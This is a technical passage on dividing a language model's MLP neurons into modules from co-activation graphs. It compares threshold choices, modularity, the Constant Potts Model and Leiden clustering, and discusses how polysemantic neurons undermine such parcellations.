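Researchers in many fields turn correlations into graphs, but they have not agreed on how to choose the threshold. *Introduction to correlation networks* (Masuda, Boyd and colleagues, 2023) describes thresholding as probably the most widespread method, but one with several problems. *Analyzing complex functional brain networks* (2013) found no consensus among brain researchers on how to choose the threshold.

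The simplest rule is a fixed score. Deng and colleagues required a correlation above 0.9, but they calculated it within single prompts, some only about 30 tokens long. Two features that are each active on only one token of such a prompt have a correlation of exactly 1 if it is the same token, which would happen by chance for roughly one in 30 such pairs. Over a million tokens of varied text, the same threshold would probably leave few pairs except near-duplicates. A fixed score is therefore hard to carry over from one study to another, even when both use the same formula.

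A second common rule fixes the density, which is the share of all possible links that the graph keeps. *Functional Network Organization Underlying Individual Differences in False Feedback Susceptibility*, a brain-imaging study, used this rule on nine brain regions so that every person's graph would have the same number of links. Because no single density is generally accepted, it repeated the analysis at 10%, 15%, 20% and 25%.

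Those percentages would be useless for neurons, because whether a giant component forms depends on the mean degree. A density of 12.5% gives a mean degree of 1 in a graph of nine regions, while a density of 10% gives a mean degree of nearly 46,000 in a graph of 458,752 neurons. Fixing the mean degree instead would avoid this problem, but for graphs with the same number of nodes, it is equivalent to fixing the density.

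A fixed density also produces links whether or not the data contain real relationships, so a model with random weights would have as many as a trained one. Bordier, Nicolini and Bifone (2017) raise a similar objection to comparisons between patients and healthy people in *Graph analysis and modularity of brain functional connectivity networks*. If correlations are weaker in patients, equal densities can admit more spurious links to the patients' graphs and exclude important links from the healthy people's graphs. The same could happen when comparing two language models or two layers.

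### Comparison with shuffled activations

A researcher can estimate the noise level from her own data by shuffling each neuron's activations independently and scoring the pairs again. This preserves each neuron's distribution of values, including the extreme ones, but removes its relationship to the other neurons. She then chooses a threshold at which the shuffled graph has a mean degree well below 1. This method works for rarely active neurons, which the Gaussian formula handles badly. To measure an edge rate of 2 in a million, she has to score many millions of shuffled pairs, but not all 105 billion.

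Simple shuffling also breaks up runs of active tokens, so it underestimates the noise. Instead, the researcher can shift each neuron's sequence of activations by a random number of tokens, moving the values that fall off the end to the beginning. This keeps nearly all the runs intact.

The more serious limitation of shuffled data is that they contain no real relationships between neurons, so in a large sample even a trivial relationship stands out. With ten million prompts, the z-score cutoff of 8 that Shilov and colleagues used corresponds to a phi of only about 0.0025. Taking connected components at such a low cutoff could easily merge most of the linked neurons. Shilov and colleagues can use this cutoff because their algorithm takes the strength of each link into account.

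A stricter version shuffles activations only among tokens of the same kind, such as the first tokens of texts or the occurrences of one word. Like a score that controls for position or token, this shuffle removes some shared causes but can also erase real modules.

### The percolation point

Some brain researchers choose the threshold by watching the largest component form or break up, a transition that physicists call percolation. Gallos, Makse and Sigman (2011) used a method very close to the parcellation recipe in *A small-world of weak ties provides optimal global integration of self-similar modules*. They scanned 16 people who responded to a visual signal with one hand and a sound with the other, at four different delays between the two, which gave 64 graphs. The nodes were voxels, small cubes of brain tissue, and a link joined two voxels if the correlation of their signals exceeded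 the threshold.

As the researchers lowered the threshold, the largest component grew in several sharp jumps, instead of the single transition of a random graph. One person's graph had three large components at a high threshold. Two were in the occipital cortex, at the back of the brain, and they merged at a correlation of 0.979. By about 0.94, the largest component included visual, auditory and motor areas. The third component, in a region involved in cognitive control, stayed separate down to low thresholds.

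Gallos and colleagues took the components at the first jump as their modules and studied the three largest in each graph. Several jumps are better evidence of structure than one, since noise also produces a single jump. But the thresholds at which components merge can be so close together that measurement error makes them hard to tell apart. Gallos and colleagues recalculated the correlations on random resamples of the data and estimated that they could distinguish values that differed by 0.005.

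Bordier and colleagues use "percolation threshold" differently, to mean the highest threshold at which the largest component is still in one piece. They tested it on simulated networks of 600 nodes, with known modules of 5 to 50 nodes, by applying three community-finding algorithms at a range of thresholds. When the data were noisy, the algorithms recovered the known modules best near the percolation threshold. Without noise, removing more links beyond that threshold made recovery worse.

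Parcellation needs a much higher threshold than the one Bordier and colleagues used, because the giant component must already have broken up. Otherwise, connected components will return it as one huge module. Bordier and colleagues could use the lower threshold because a second algorithm then divided the component. *A Percolation-based Thresholding Method with Applications in Functional Connectivity Analysis* (2017) describes a similar method, whose thresholds are also much too low for parcellation. In brain data, they fell between the median and the 75th percentile of the link weights, so the method kept between a quarter and a half of all links.

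*Hierarchical organization of functional connectivity in the mouse brain* (2016) tracks the number of components instead of the size of the largest component, which gives a clearer signal in small networks. In a graph of neurons, this number would mainly reflect neurons becoming disconnected one at a time, so counting only components above a minimum size would be more informative.

### Persistence and replication

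A researcher can also look for groups that persist across a wide range of thresholds instead of choosing a single one. Each component forms at one score and merges into a larger component at a lower one, and the gap between the two scores measures its persistence. In the six-neuron example, ABC has a gap of 0.26 (from 0.71 to 0.45), while AB has a gap of 0.09. Because each group can have its own range, this rule can find both strongly and weakly linked modules.

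However, the gaps depend on the scale of the scores. Taking the logarithm of every score would leave the order of the mergers unchanged but could change which groups persist longest. Chaining can also make a component gain one neuron at a time as the threshold falls, so the researcher has to decide how much it can change before it counts as a different group. Persistence also favours groups of near-duplicate neurons, because their scores are so high.

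A researcher can check whichever threshold she chooses by testing whether the parcellation replicates. She divides the texts into two halves, builds a parcellation from each, and compares the two parcellations. She should keep each text whole, because splitting by token would put neighbouring words from the same passage in both halves.

The two halves can agree perfectly on a useless parcellation. A very low threshold gives one giant component in both halves, and a very high one gives only single neurons in both. Between these extremes, a measure that counts all pairs of neurons can still be misleading. Suppose each half produces a thousand groups of ten neurons, with all other neurons alone, and no two neurons are together in both halves. The parcellations still agree on more than 99.999% of pairs, because nearly all pairs are apart in both. It is better to take only the pairs that are together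 in at least one half and count how many are together in both, which in this example is none.

Good agreement between the two halves of a sample can still have an unspecific cause. For example, neurons that share a response to punctuation will correlate in both halves of any ordinary sample. Comparing two different kinds of text, such as encyclopedia articles and computer code, is a stricter test. Hero describes a similar approach for gene data, which screens for correlations that remain large under two different treatments. Replication can also fail for real data. Masuda and colleagues note that networks of psychological symptoms have reproduced poorly across samples, probably in part because of measurement error.

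### What a study should report

Shuffling can show that a threshold is too low, and persistence and replication can help to choose among the higher ones. Since none of these rules is decisive, readers need enough information to see how much the modules depend on the choice. A study should report:

- The number of tokens and texts, and how many neurons were active too rarely to score reliably.
- The component-size curve, which shows the share of neurons in the largest component at each threshold, along with the size of the second-largest component and the number of components above a stated minimum size.
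- The same curve for shuffled activations, with a description of how the researcher shuffled them.
- The share of neurons left alone at the chosen threshold. If 95% are alone, the modules describe only 5% of the model's neurons.
- The distribution of degrees, the rule for removing hubs, and what happens to the components if the hubs stay in.
- The agreement between data halves, calculated from pairs that are together in at least one half.
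- The share of neurons that change modules when the threshold moves by about the measurement error of a link.
- The rule for choosing the threshold and the number of thresholds the researcher tried. If she chose the one whose modules gave the best ablation results, she should report a final test on prompts that played no part in the choice.

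## Other ways to divide the same graph

A single link can hold a connected component together, which is why chaining, hubs and stray links between modules distort the results so much. The main alternatives divide the same co-activation graph, usually after the same threshold has removed the weakest links, but they separate groups based on how heavily the groups are linked instead of whether any path joins them.

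### Average linkage

Average-linkage clustering builds a tree of mergers as single linkage does, but scores two groups by their average link, counting missing links as zero.

At a threshold of 0.4, all seven links in the six-neuron graph survive, and connected components return one module. Average linkage merges A with B at 0.80 and D with E at 0.75. C joins A and B at 0.665, the average of its links to them (0.71 and 0.62), and F joins D and E at 0.62. The last merger would combine ABC with DEF. Only one of the nine pairs of neurons between those groups has a link, CD at 0.45, so the average is 0.45 / 9 = 0.05. Single linkage makes the same merger at 0.45.

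Larger groups are better protected against false links. Two modules of 459 neurons each have about 211,000 pairs between them, so one false link with a perfect score of 1 raises their average score by only about 0.000005.

But average linkage also breaks up loose groups that may be real. Suppose a general neuron is linked to six specific neurons with a strength of 0.5 each, and the six never fire with one another, like the parent and child features that O'Neill and colleagues found. Connected components keep all seven together at any threshold up to 0.5. Average linkage adds the last of the six only when the threshold drops to 0.5 / 6, or about 0.08.

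### Cutting the graph

Other methods start with the whole graph and choose where to cut it. Newman explains in *Modularity and community structure in networks* why it fails to choose the cut that minimises the total weight of the removed links. That total is lowest when every node stays in one group and nothing is cut. If the researcher forbids that, the next lowest total often comes from detaching a single node.

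Balanced partitioning avoids both outcomes by fixing the number and sizes of the groups in advance. It is typically used to divide tasks among the processors of a parallel computer so that the processors exchange as little data as possible. Applied to neurons, it prevents a giant component from appearing, but the researcher has to choose the right sizes. If she asks for two groups of three in the six-neuron graph, the best division is ABC and DEF. If she asks for three groups of two, it is AB, CD and EF, which puts C and D together although the link between them is the weakest in the graph. Dividing the neurons of Llama-3.1-8B into a thousand equal groups would likewise put the six "an" neurons in a group with about 453 others. Newman points out that graph partitioning aims for the best division whether or not a good one exists. That makes sense for parallel computing, since every task needs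 a processor, but not for finding out whether a model has modules.

The normalized cut, which Filan and colleagues used on weight graphs, discourages lopsided divisions without forbidding them. It divides the weight of the cut links by each group's total link weight and adds the two results. For ABC and DEF, the score is 0.45 / 4.71 + 0.45 / 4.43, or about 0.20. Detaching F alone gives a worse score, 1.16, because all of F's links are cut.

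Spectral clustering approximates the lowest normalized cut by assigning each node a real number instead of a group label, which turns the task into finding eigenvectors. *Fast communication-efficient spectral clustering over distributed data* (2019) describes a version that rounds the numbers in one eigenvector to get two groups, then repeats the process on each group until it reaches a preset number of groups. For the six neurons A to F, the eigenvector's values are roughly 1.5, 1.5, 1.0, −1.1, −1.6 and −1.6. The positive values group ABC and the negative values group DEF. C and D, which the weak link connects, have the values closest to zero.

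Spectral clustering is closely related to connected components. Let W be the matrix of link weights and D the diagonal matrix of each node's total weight. *A Tutorial on Spectral Clustering* (2007) proves that the number of zero eigenvalues of D − W equals the number of connected components, and that the matching eigenvectors mark which nodes belong to which component. *A New Spectral Clustering Algorithm* (2017) gives the intuition for graphs where only a few weak links join the groups. The matrix is close to that of the graph without those links, so its eigenvectors still nearly mark the groups.

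Thresholding causes a problem here because every neuron left without links is its own component and adds another zero eigenvalue. If half the neurons are isolated, a request for a thousand groups could return a thousand single neurons. The researcher has to set the isolated neurons aside first and still has to choose the number of groups. Xu tried five values from 4 to 12 and kept the one that best matched an existing classification of the attention heads. Such a classification is rarely available for MLP neurons.

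### Modularity

Newman's alternative is to compare the links inside each group with the number expected by chance. This measure, modularity, is

Q = Σ [ e_c / m − ( K_c / 2m )² ]

where the sum runs over groups, e_c is the total link weight inside group c, K_c is the sum of its nodes' degrees (counting link weights), and m is the total link weight in the graph. The squared term is the share of links that would fall inside the group if the links were placed at random while every node kept its degree. Putting all the nodes in one group gives Q = 0. Dividing the six neurons into ABC and DEF gives

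Q = (2.13 / 4.57 − (4.71 / 9.14)²) + (1.99 / 4.57 − (4.43 / 9.14)²) ≈ 0.40

Modularity doesn't require setting the number of groups in advance, and it partly corrects for hubs. A neuron with thousands of links would have many links to any group by chance, so those links count little towards placing it in that group.

Modularity's best-known fault is the resolution limit, which Fortunato and Barthélemy (2007) demonstrated in *Resolution limit in community detection* with a ring of 30 groups. Each group has five nodes, all linked to one another, and a single link joins it to the next group. The natural division into 30 groups has a modularity of 0.876, but merging neighbouring groups into 15 pairs raises it to 0.888.

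The random comparison causes this. Merging two groups raises Q if the weight between them is more than K₁K₂ / 2m, the weight expected by chance. As the graph grows, so does m, and the expected weight eventually falls below that of a single link. One link between the groups is then enough for merging them to raise Q, however distinct they are.

Maximising modularity can merge small groups of neurons even when the graph has few links. Suppose two groups of six neurons each have all 15 possible internal links, one link to each other, and one link each to the rest of the graph. Modularity favours merging them as soon as the graph has more than 512 links. The neurons of Llama-3.1-8B need about 229,000 links just to reach a mean degree of 1, so maximising modularity could easily merge groups the size of the "an" group into larger ones. Because merging depends on the total number of links, adding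 links among neurons in layer 30 can also cause two groups in layer 2 to merge.

Fortunato and Barthélemy suggest searching each group separately for smaller groups. Another remedy is to multiply the chance term by an adjustable factor, with higher values giving smaller groups. In *Limited resolution in complex network community detection with Potts model approach* (2007), Kumpula, Saramäki and colleagues showed that this changes the limit but does not remove it, and that no known principle sets the right value. They doubt that any single value can find all the groups when group sizes vary widely. Group sizes do vary widely in most real networks, according to the review *Community detection in graphs* (2009).

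### The Constant Potts Model

Traag, Van Dooren and Nesterov (2011), in *Narrow scope for resolution-limit-free community detection*, replaced the random comparison with a constant. In their Constant Potts Model (CPM), the best division is the one with the highest value of

H = Σ [ e_c − γ × n_c(n_c − 1) / 2 ]

where n_c is the number of nodes in group c. Each group earns its internal link weight and pays a fixed price γ for every pair of nodes it contains, linked or not.

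Consider merging two groups R and T. If E(R, T) is the total link weight between them, the merger adds E(R, T) to the score and costs γ × n_R × n_T, so it is worthwhile if

E(R, T) / (n_R × n_T) > γ

The left side is the average link between the two groups, so γ sets a threshold on that average, whereas the original recipe thresholds individual links.

With all six neurons in one group, H = 4.57 − 15γ. Splitting them into ABC and DEF excludes the CD link's 0.45 from the score and reduces the number of within-group pairs to 6, so H = 4.12 − 6γ. The split scores higher when 9γ > 0.45, or γ > 0.05. Among the other cuts, the lowest threshold is 1.33 / 8, or about 0.17, for separating AB or EF from the rest.

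| Value of γ | Best division |
|---|---|
| Below 0.05 | ABCDEF |
| 0.05 to 0.62 | ABC, DEF |
| 0.62 to 0.665 | ABC, DE, F |
| 0.665 to 0.75 | AB, C, DE, F |
| 0.75 to 0.80 | AB, C, D, E, F |
| Above 0.80 | Six single neurons |

These figures depend on the earlier threshold, which removed the eight weak scores between ABC and DEF. If those scores had stayed in the graph at 0.1 each, the split would have become worthwhile only at (0.45 + 0.8) / 9, or about 0.14.

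The CPM can also recover all three modules in the earlier example where the third module, GHI, has internal links of 0.35, which connected components could not do at any threshold. If the researcher lowers the threshold to 0.3 and then applies the CPM, any γ between 0.05 and 0.35 gives ABC, DEF and GHI. The CD link is stronger than any link in GHI, but it is the only link among the nine pairs between ABC and DEF, while every pair in GHI is linked.

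In the ring of five-node groups, neighbouring groups share one link among 25 pairs, so the CPM keeps them apart at any γ above 0.04, however many groups the ring has. Traag, Van Dooren and Nesterov call a method resolution-limit-free if any selection of groups from its best division is still the best division of their nodes after the rest of the graph is removed. They proved that the CPM has this property and modularity does not. *Axioms for Distanceless Graph Partitioning* (2023) objects that the definition does not fully address the original problem. A method can satisfy it and still merge obvious groups, as the CPM does on this ring when γ is below 0.04.

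A researcher therefore still has to choose γ. The 2011 paper tested the CPM on artificial networks, with γ calculated from the known link densities inside and between the true groups, and the method recovered those groups very well. Setting γ to the average density of the whole graph gave much worse results. Nobody knows the true densities for neurons, and one value of γ may not suit the whole model. In Shilov and colleagues' ablation tests, the groups found at the best single γ passed on 5.74% of prompts, compared with 10.28% for groups from six values combined.

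### Connected components as the coarsest case

The six-neuron graph stays whole when γ is below 0.05. More generally, the best CPM division of any thresholded graph consists of exactly its connected components when γ is positive and small enough.

1. No group in the best division extends beyond one component. Suppose a group contains two sets of neurons, S and T, with no links between them. Separating them loses no link weight and saves γ × n_S × n_T, so the division was not the best. This holds for any γ above zero.

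2. If γ is small enough, no component is worth dividing. Suppose a division breaks a component of s neurons into several groups. Because the component is connected, at least one link joins two of these groups. Let w be the weight of the weakest link in the graph. Merging the two groups adds at least w. They have at most s neurons between them, so they form at most s² / 4 cross-group pairs, and the merger costs at most γs² / 4. It therefore raises the score whenever γ < 4w / s².

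If γ is positive and below 4w / s² for the largest component, both steps apply and the components are the only best division. At γ = 0, they tie with a single group containing every neuron.

For the six neurons, 4w / s² = 4 × 0.45 / 36 = 0.05. Here the bound is exact because the weakest link is also the only one between two equal halves. In general, the exact value at which a component C first breaks up is the minimum of

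E(S, C − S) / (n_S × n_(C−S))

over all ways of dividing it into S and the rest. *Graph Clustering in All Parameter Regimes* (2019) calls the division that minimises this ratio the scaled sparsest cut. Veldt, Gleich and Wirth (2017), in *Unifying Sparsest Cut, Cluster Deletion, and Modularity Clustering Objectives with Correlation Clustering*, showed that raising the parameter of a closely related objective leads from this cut at one end to small, densely linked groups at the other.

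The first step of the proof also shows that every group the CPM finds, at any positive γ, lies inside a single component. Connected components are therefore the coarsest parcellation this family can produce from a given thresholded graph. The range of γ that gives this result can be tiny. If a giant component consists of two sets of 50,000 neurons joined by one link of 0.45, splitting it improves the CPM's score once γ exceeds about 2 × 10⁻¹⁰. Almost any value a researcher would try therefore separates the two sets.

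### The Leiden algorithm

An objective only scores divisions, so a researcher still needs a way to find a good one. Maximising modularity is NP-hard, so no known algorithm does it efficiently in every case. *Learning Resolution Parameters for Graph Clustering* (2019) states that the objective Veldt and colleagues studied is also NP-hard to optimise.

Average linkage, like the CPM, merges groups by their average link, and cutting its tree at γ gives the best division of the six neurons at every γ. But it cannot undo a merger, so it can miss the best division of other graphs. *From Louvain to Leiden* (Traag, Waltman and van Eck, 2018) gives an example with eight nodes and γ = 1. Two of the nodes share a link of 3, and each also has three links of 1.5 to its own tight group of three. Any method that always makes the best available merger pairs the two nodes first and ends with a score of 14,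 whereas putting each of them with its own group scores 15.

The Leiden algorithm, which the same paper introduced, can use either modularity or the CPM. It starts with every node alone and repeats three phases:

1. It visits the nodes in random order and moves each to the group that raises the score most. When a node moves, its neighbours outside the new group go back in the queue for another visit.
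2. It rebuilds each group from single nodes, merging only parts that are well connected to the rest of the group. It picks among the mergers that don't lower the score at random, with better ones more likely. A group may come out of this phase in several pieces.
3. It turns each piece into a single node of a smaller graph and starts again on that graph.

The older Louvain algorithm lacks the second phase. It can move a node that was the only link between two parts of a group, leaving those parts disconnected but still in the same group. In tests on six real networks, up to 16% of Louvain's groups were disconnected and up to 25% were badly connected. Neither connected components nor Leiden's groups can be disconnected.

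Running Leiden repeatedly, each time from its previous result, converges on groups that can't be improved by splitting any one of them in two. With the CPM, this means that the average link between any part of a group and the rest of that group is at least γ. The result need not be the best possible, because the eight-node division with a score of 14 also meets this condition.

Leiden is fast enough for graphs of this size if they are sparse. One of the test networks had 374,511 nodes with about 80 links each, similar in scale to a thresholded graph of Llama-3.1-8B. On a network of 9.8 million nodes, the first run took about two minutes and later runs about 40 seconds each, but it took more than 750 runs on average to reach one that left the division unchanged. Using all 105 billion scores as links would make the graph far too large, so a threshold is useful even for a method that does not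 need one in principle.

### What the alternatives cost

Finding connected components is even faster, since a program needs to look at each link only once. Researchers who use the same scores and threshold always get the same modules, and they don't have to choose a random seed or a number of groups. A study that uses Leiden also has to report γ, the seed and the number of runs. Two Leiden runs can produce different groups with nearly equal quality scores.

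The more serious problem is that these methods return tidy groups even from graphs that have no modules. The earlier example arranged a thousand neurons along a line, with no boundary anywhere between arithmetic and grammar. Joining the two ends makes a ring in which each neuron has a link of 1 to the next. Connected components return one module, which at least shows that the graph has no gaps. Maximising modularity cuts the ring into about 32 groups with Q = 0.94, far above the 0.3 or 0.4 beyond which Fortunato and Barthélemy say modules are usually clearly present. The CPM with γ = 0.02 cuts it into a hundred groups of ten. The cuts could start at any of ten equally good places, and the random seed determines which one Leiden uses.

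A high score therefore needs to be compared with that of a graph without modules, because, as Fortunato and Barthélemy warn, random graphs can also reach high modularity. Shuffling the activations, as in the choice of threshold, tests only whether the neurons are related at all. A stricter comparison swaps the ends of the links at random while keeping each neuron's number of links. For the ring, this produces one or more new rings with nearly the same Q, which shows that the groups are an artefact.

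Swapping the ends of links also destroys triangles, which are common in graphs built from correlations whether or not those graphs have modules. If each neuron on the ring were linked to its five nearest neighbours on either side, the best Q would be about 0.89, far higher than in the rewired graph, even though the ring would still have no boundaries. Repeated runs with different seeds can reveal this, because the cuts fall in different places on the ring each time, whereas clearly separated modules should keep the same members.

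## Whether neurons are the right unit and belong to one module each

Connected components, average linkage and the Leiden algorithm all put each neuron in exactly one group. If many neurons take part in several unrelated functions, changing the threshold or the algorithm won't help, because no correct division into separate groups exists.

### More features than neurons

A neuron is polysemantic if it responds to several unrelated things. *DUNE* (2026), which presents a method for splitting such neurons, gives examples from one layer of Gemma 3 270M, a small Google model. One neuron responds to both web styling and conversational prose, and another responds to passages about chemistry, biology and software.

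A common explanation for polysemantic neurons is superposition, in which a model represents more features than it has neurons by reusing the same neurons in different combinations. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), an article in Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread, studied how polysemantic neurons arise in models small enough to understand fully.

Suppose a model has four neurons, A to D, and each feature turns on a different pair of them. There are six pairs, so the four neurons can represent six features, and each neuron is active for three of them. This works as long as the features rarely occur together. If the features for AB and CD are both present, all four neurons are on, and the activations are the same as when the features for AC and BD are present.

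Suppose four neurons represent six features, with a different pair of neurons for each feature. Each neuron then represents three features and shares one of them with each other neuron. If the features are all equally rare, every pair of neurons has a phi coefficient of about 1/3. A threshold of 0.3 puts all four neurons in one module, and a threshold of 0.4 leaves each neuron on its own. No partitioning method could recover the six pairs, because they overlap and a partition puts each neuron in only one module.

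Neurons can also be polysemantic without superposition, as the forum post *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* points out. Suppose a model has two neurons and two features. One feature raises both neurons' activations, while the other raises the first neuron's and lowers the second's. Each neuron responds to both features, even though the model has as many neurons as features. Polysemanticity poses the same problem for parcellation whether or not superposition causes it.

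### How a shared neuron merges two modules

Suppose two modules respond to different signals that are equally rare and never occur together. When a module's signal is present, each of its neurons fires with probability q, independently of the others. Another neuron, S, belongs to both modules and fires whenever either signal is present.

Two neurons in the same module then have a phi of about q. S fires on twice as many tokens as each signal appears on, so its phi with a neuron in either module is about √(q/2).

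| Probability q | Link within a module | Link to S | Thresholds that keep both modules whole and separate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.67 | Above 0.67, up to 0.90 |
| 0.7 | 0.70 | 0.59 | Above 0.59, up to 0.70 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | None |
| 0.3 | 0.30 | 0.39 | None |

When q is below 0.5, the shared neuron S has stronger links to the modules than their own members have to each other, so any threshold that removes S's links also splits both modules into single neurons. Even when a threshold can separate the modules and keep each one intact, it leaves S in a group of its own, although S belongs to both.

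A rising threshold can also disconnect some of a module's members before it removes the bridge. Suppose most neurons in each module have q = 0.9, but one has q = 0.4. Its links to the reliable neurons have weight √(0.9 × 0.4) = 0.60, while S's links to them have weight 0.67, so that neuron drops out before S does.

Neurons with two about equally common functions pose the greatest risk of merging modules. If S served ten equally common signals, its links would be √(q/10), or 0.3 for q = 0.9, so a moderate threshold would isolate it. If S served two signals and one accounted for 90% of the tokens on which it fires, its links to that signal's module would be 0.90 and its links to the other module 0.30, so the same threshold would remove only the weaker links.

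Very few shared neurons are enough to ruin a parcellation. In the earlier example of a thousand modules in Llama-3.1-8B, a giant component appeared at about 500 links between modules. A neuron shared by two modules has the same effect as one of those links, so about 500 shared neurons, or 0.1% of the model's neurons, would produce a giant component.

Some of these bridging neurons are articulation points, which are nodes whose removal splits a component. A researcher can remove each one and list it as a member of every piece it linked. But if two modules share two neurons, this method misses both, because removing either one leaves the modules connected through the other.

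Algorithms that find dense groups can separate the two modules, but they must still assign S to only one. Shilov and colleagues acknowledge this limitation in their Leiden communities.

### Why neurons might be special

If neurons were arbitrary axes, there would be little reason to expect each one to have a coherent function. The residual stream's coordinates are arbitrary because one could rotate them and adjust every weight matrix that reads or writes them without changing the model's predictions.

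The same is not true of an MLP's hidden units, because of the nonlinearity. If two ReLU units receive the inputs (1, −1), their outputs are (1, 0). If we first rotate the inputs by 45 degrees, they become (√2, 0), which ReLU leaves unchanged, and rotating back gives (1, −1) instead of (1, 0). The result therefore depends on which axes ReLU is applied along, and researchers call such axes a privileged basis.

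This shows only that a model could benefit from aligning its features with neurons, not that training makes it do so.

### Circuits in the neuron basis

Arora and colleagues tested this by comparing the size of circuits built from different units. A circuit here is a set of units that accounts for a model's behaviour on a task. They gave Llama-3.1-8B incomplete sentences such as "The secretaries near the cars" and measured how much more likely it was to produce the correct verb form than the incorrect one. They used four sentence templates, each with 300 sentence pairs for choosing the circuit and 40 for testing it.

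They ranked the units by attribution, kept the top ones, and set the rest to their average activations. If m is the model's average preference for the correct verb, then

faithfulness = (m(circuit) − m(none)) / (m(full model) − m(none))

where "none" means that every unit has its average activation. A value of 1 means that the circuit reproduces the full model's preference. They also ran the reverse test, called completeness, which removes the circuit and keeps everything else. The ideal score there is 0.

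The comparison depended on the attribution method. With integrated gradients, which averages the gradient over several steps between two prompts, the neuron circuits were somewhat larger than the SAE circuits. With RelP, which replaces the model's nonlinear operations with linear approximations when calculating gradients, the difference disappeared. About 200 neurons were enough for nearly perfect scores on both tests. Further tests on two Gemma 2 models supported the result.

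In a second experiment, the researchers gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct 50 questions like "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" For the Dallas question, they found 257 neurons with high attribution scores and selected 23 with particularly meaningful descriptions. These fell into six groups, including one for Texas and one for saying the name of a capital. Changing the activations of five of the six groups changed the model's top answer. Adjusting just one "say a capital" neuron made the model name the state instead of its capital on most of the 50 questions.

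This is good evidence that neurons can be useful units, but the six groups came from human judgement rather than an algorithm. Arora and colleagues say their circuits still contain too many neurons to interpret easily. They call for principled ways to cluster the neurons, and parcellation is one candidate.

A neuron can belong to several small circuits, so finding small circuits doesn't prove that each neuron has only one function. In the four-neuron example, every feature has a circuit of two neurons, but every neuron serves three features. Parcellation depends on how many functions each neuron has, which circuit size doesn't measure.

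A neuron can also be active in very different texts while doing the same job. Shilov and colleagues cite a study by Feucht and colleagues (2026), which found 28 neurons in one layer of Llama-3.1-8B that add numbers in base 10. The model uses them for sums and for questions about months, weekdays and hours.

### How many neurons have one function?

OpenAI used GPT-4 to describe every neuron in GPT-2, but few of the descriptions predicted the neurons' behaviour well. According to *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, just over 1,000 neurons had descriptions whose predictions correlated with their real behaviour at 0.8 or more. That is about 0.3% of the 307,200 neurons in the version of GPT-2 used. People did better on other models. *Anthropic's SoLU (Softmax Linear Unit)*, a forum post, reports that a person could quickly find a clear hypothesis for 35% of ordinary MLP neurons.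 A different activation function raised this to 60%, but may have hidden other features.

In his essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, published on 15 October 2026, Nick Cammarata argues that most of this apparent disorder came from poor tools and explanations. Cammarata launched the OpenAI project and now works at the interpretability company Goodfire. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* describes one of his examples, an image-model neuron that responds to both animal faces and the fronts of cars. He now thinks it detects pointed shapes, because it responds to cats and foxes but not to a dobermann.

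Cammarata estimates that about 70% of neurons in a random sample of 500 from GPT-2 XL have one main meaning. The blogger thezvi, in *I Can See Everything*, quotes his results for Qwen3-32B, a larger and more recent model. In these results, the positive and negative sides of each neuron are counted separately, as two poles. About 90% of poles had one main job, often with small related offshoots, and about 7% had two related jobs. Cammarata did not yet understand the remaining 2–4%.

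The 70% and 0.3% figures are for the same model, so much of the difference must come from the methods and from what counts as a meaning. According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'*, Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, thinks that the essay defines a single meaning too loosely and that several of its examples still look polysemantic. Cammarata himself describes the audit of Qwen3-32B as preliminary.

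Shilov and colleagues also cite *Neurons as an interpretable basis* (2026), a Goodfire study. In it, Tigges and colleagues found evidence of sparse neuron computation in a mixture-of-experts model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, and wrote short descriptions that could predict when neurons would be strongly active.

A neuron's strongest activations may be a poor guide to everything it does. Oikarinen and Weng, in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, found that a neuron's highest activations account for only a very small percentage of its causal effect. Lower activations often come from very different inputs. In parcellation, a high cutoff for "active" therefore removes many secondary functions, and with them many connections between modules, but it also ignores much of what the neurons do.

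Cammarata's alternative to superposition is recursive generalization, in which a neuron acquires new meanings related to its existing ones. One neuron began by detecting "iy", then learned to detect "diy", and eventually "do it yourself". Even if this explains why the meanings share a neuron, the neuron could still link a module for spelling to one for home improvement.

His figures are also compatible with far more bridges than parcellation can handle. If 7% of the poles in Llama-3.1-8B had two jobs, there would be about 64,000 such poles. If only one in a hundred of them linked two different modules, the roughly 640 bridges would be enough to create a giant component among a thousand modules.

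### Using smaller units

One solution is to build the graph from SAE features. If a neuron has two unrelated functions, an SAE can represent them as separate features, which removes the link the neuron created between their modules. Anthropic's *Decomposing language models into understandable components* describes an early case in which researchers broke down 512 neurons into more than 4,000 features. A rater who didn't know which units were which found the features easier to interpret than the neurons.

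The modules are then groups of features rather than neurons, and they depend on the SAE. Arora and colleagues point out that SAEs only approximate the original activations, and that they can split one concept across several features or fail to fully separate concepts. The graph is also larger. The SAEs in their comparison had 32,768 features per layer, so using one for every layer of Llama-3.1-8B would give about a million nodes and five times as many pairs as in a graph of neurons.

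*DUNE* keeps the connection to individual neurons by splitting each one into subunits. The neuron that responds to web styling and conversation has 24 subunits, which respond to more specific patterns such as web styling alone. Ideally, S would become two subunits, one for each module. But with 20 subunits per neuron, the graph for Llama-3.1-8B would have about 9 million nodes and 40 trillion pairs. Subunits that are too specific could also break up real modules.

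### Letting groups overlap

Another option is to keep the neurons but let each one belong to several groups. Shafran, Geiger and Geva (2025), in *Decomposing MLP Activations into Interpretable Features via Semi-Nonnegative Matrix Factorization*, start with the same kind of activation table as parcellation but don't build a graph. Let A be the table for one MLP layer, with a row for each neuron and a column for each token. They look for two smaller matrices such that

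A ≈ ZY

Each column of Z describes one group by giving every neuron a weight, which can be positive or negative. The corresponding row of Y gives the strength of that group's contribution to each token, which can't be negative. The researcher chooses the number of groups, k.

The algorithm begins with random matrices and updates Z and Y in turn to reduce the total squared error. It keeps only the largest weights in each column of Z and sets the rest to zero, so each group contains relatively few neurons. Groups can overlap because a neuron can have nonzero weights in several columns.

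Suppose neurons 1 and 2 follow one signal, neurons 3 and 4 follow another, and S follows both. With k = 2, the method can put neurons 1, 2 and S in one column and neurons 3, 4 and S in the other, whereas connected components would merge all five. But the model is additive, so when both signals are present, S's activity should be about the sum of what each signal would produce alone, which would not be true of a neuron that is simply on or off.

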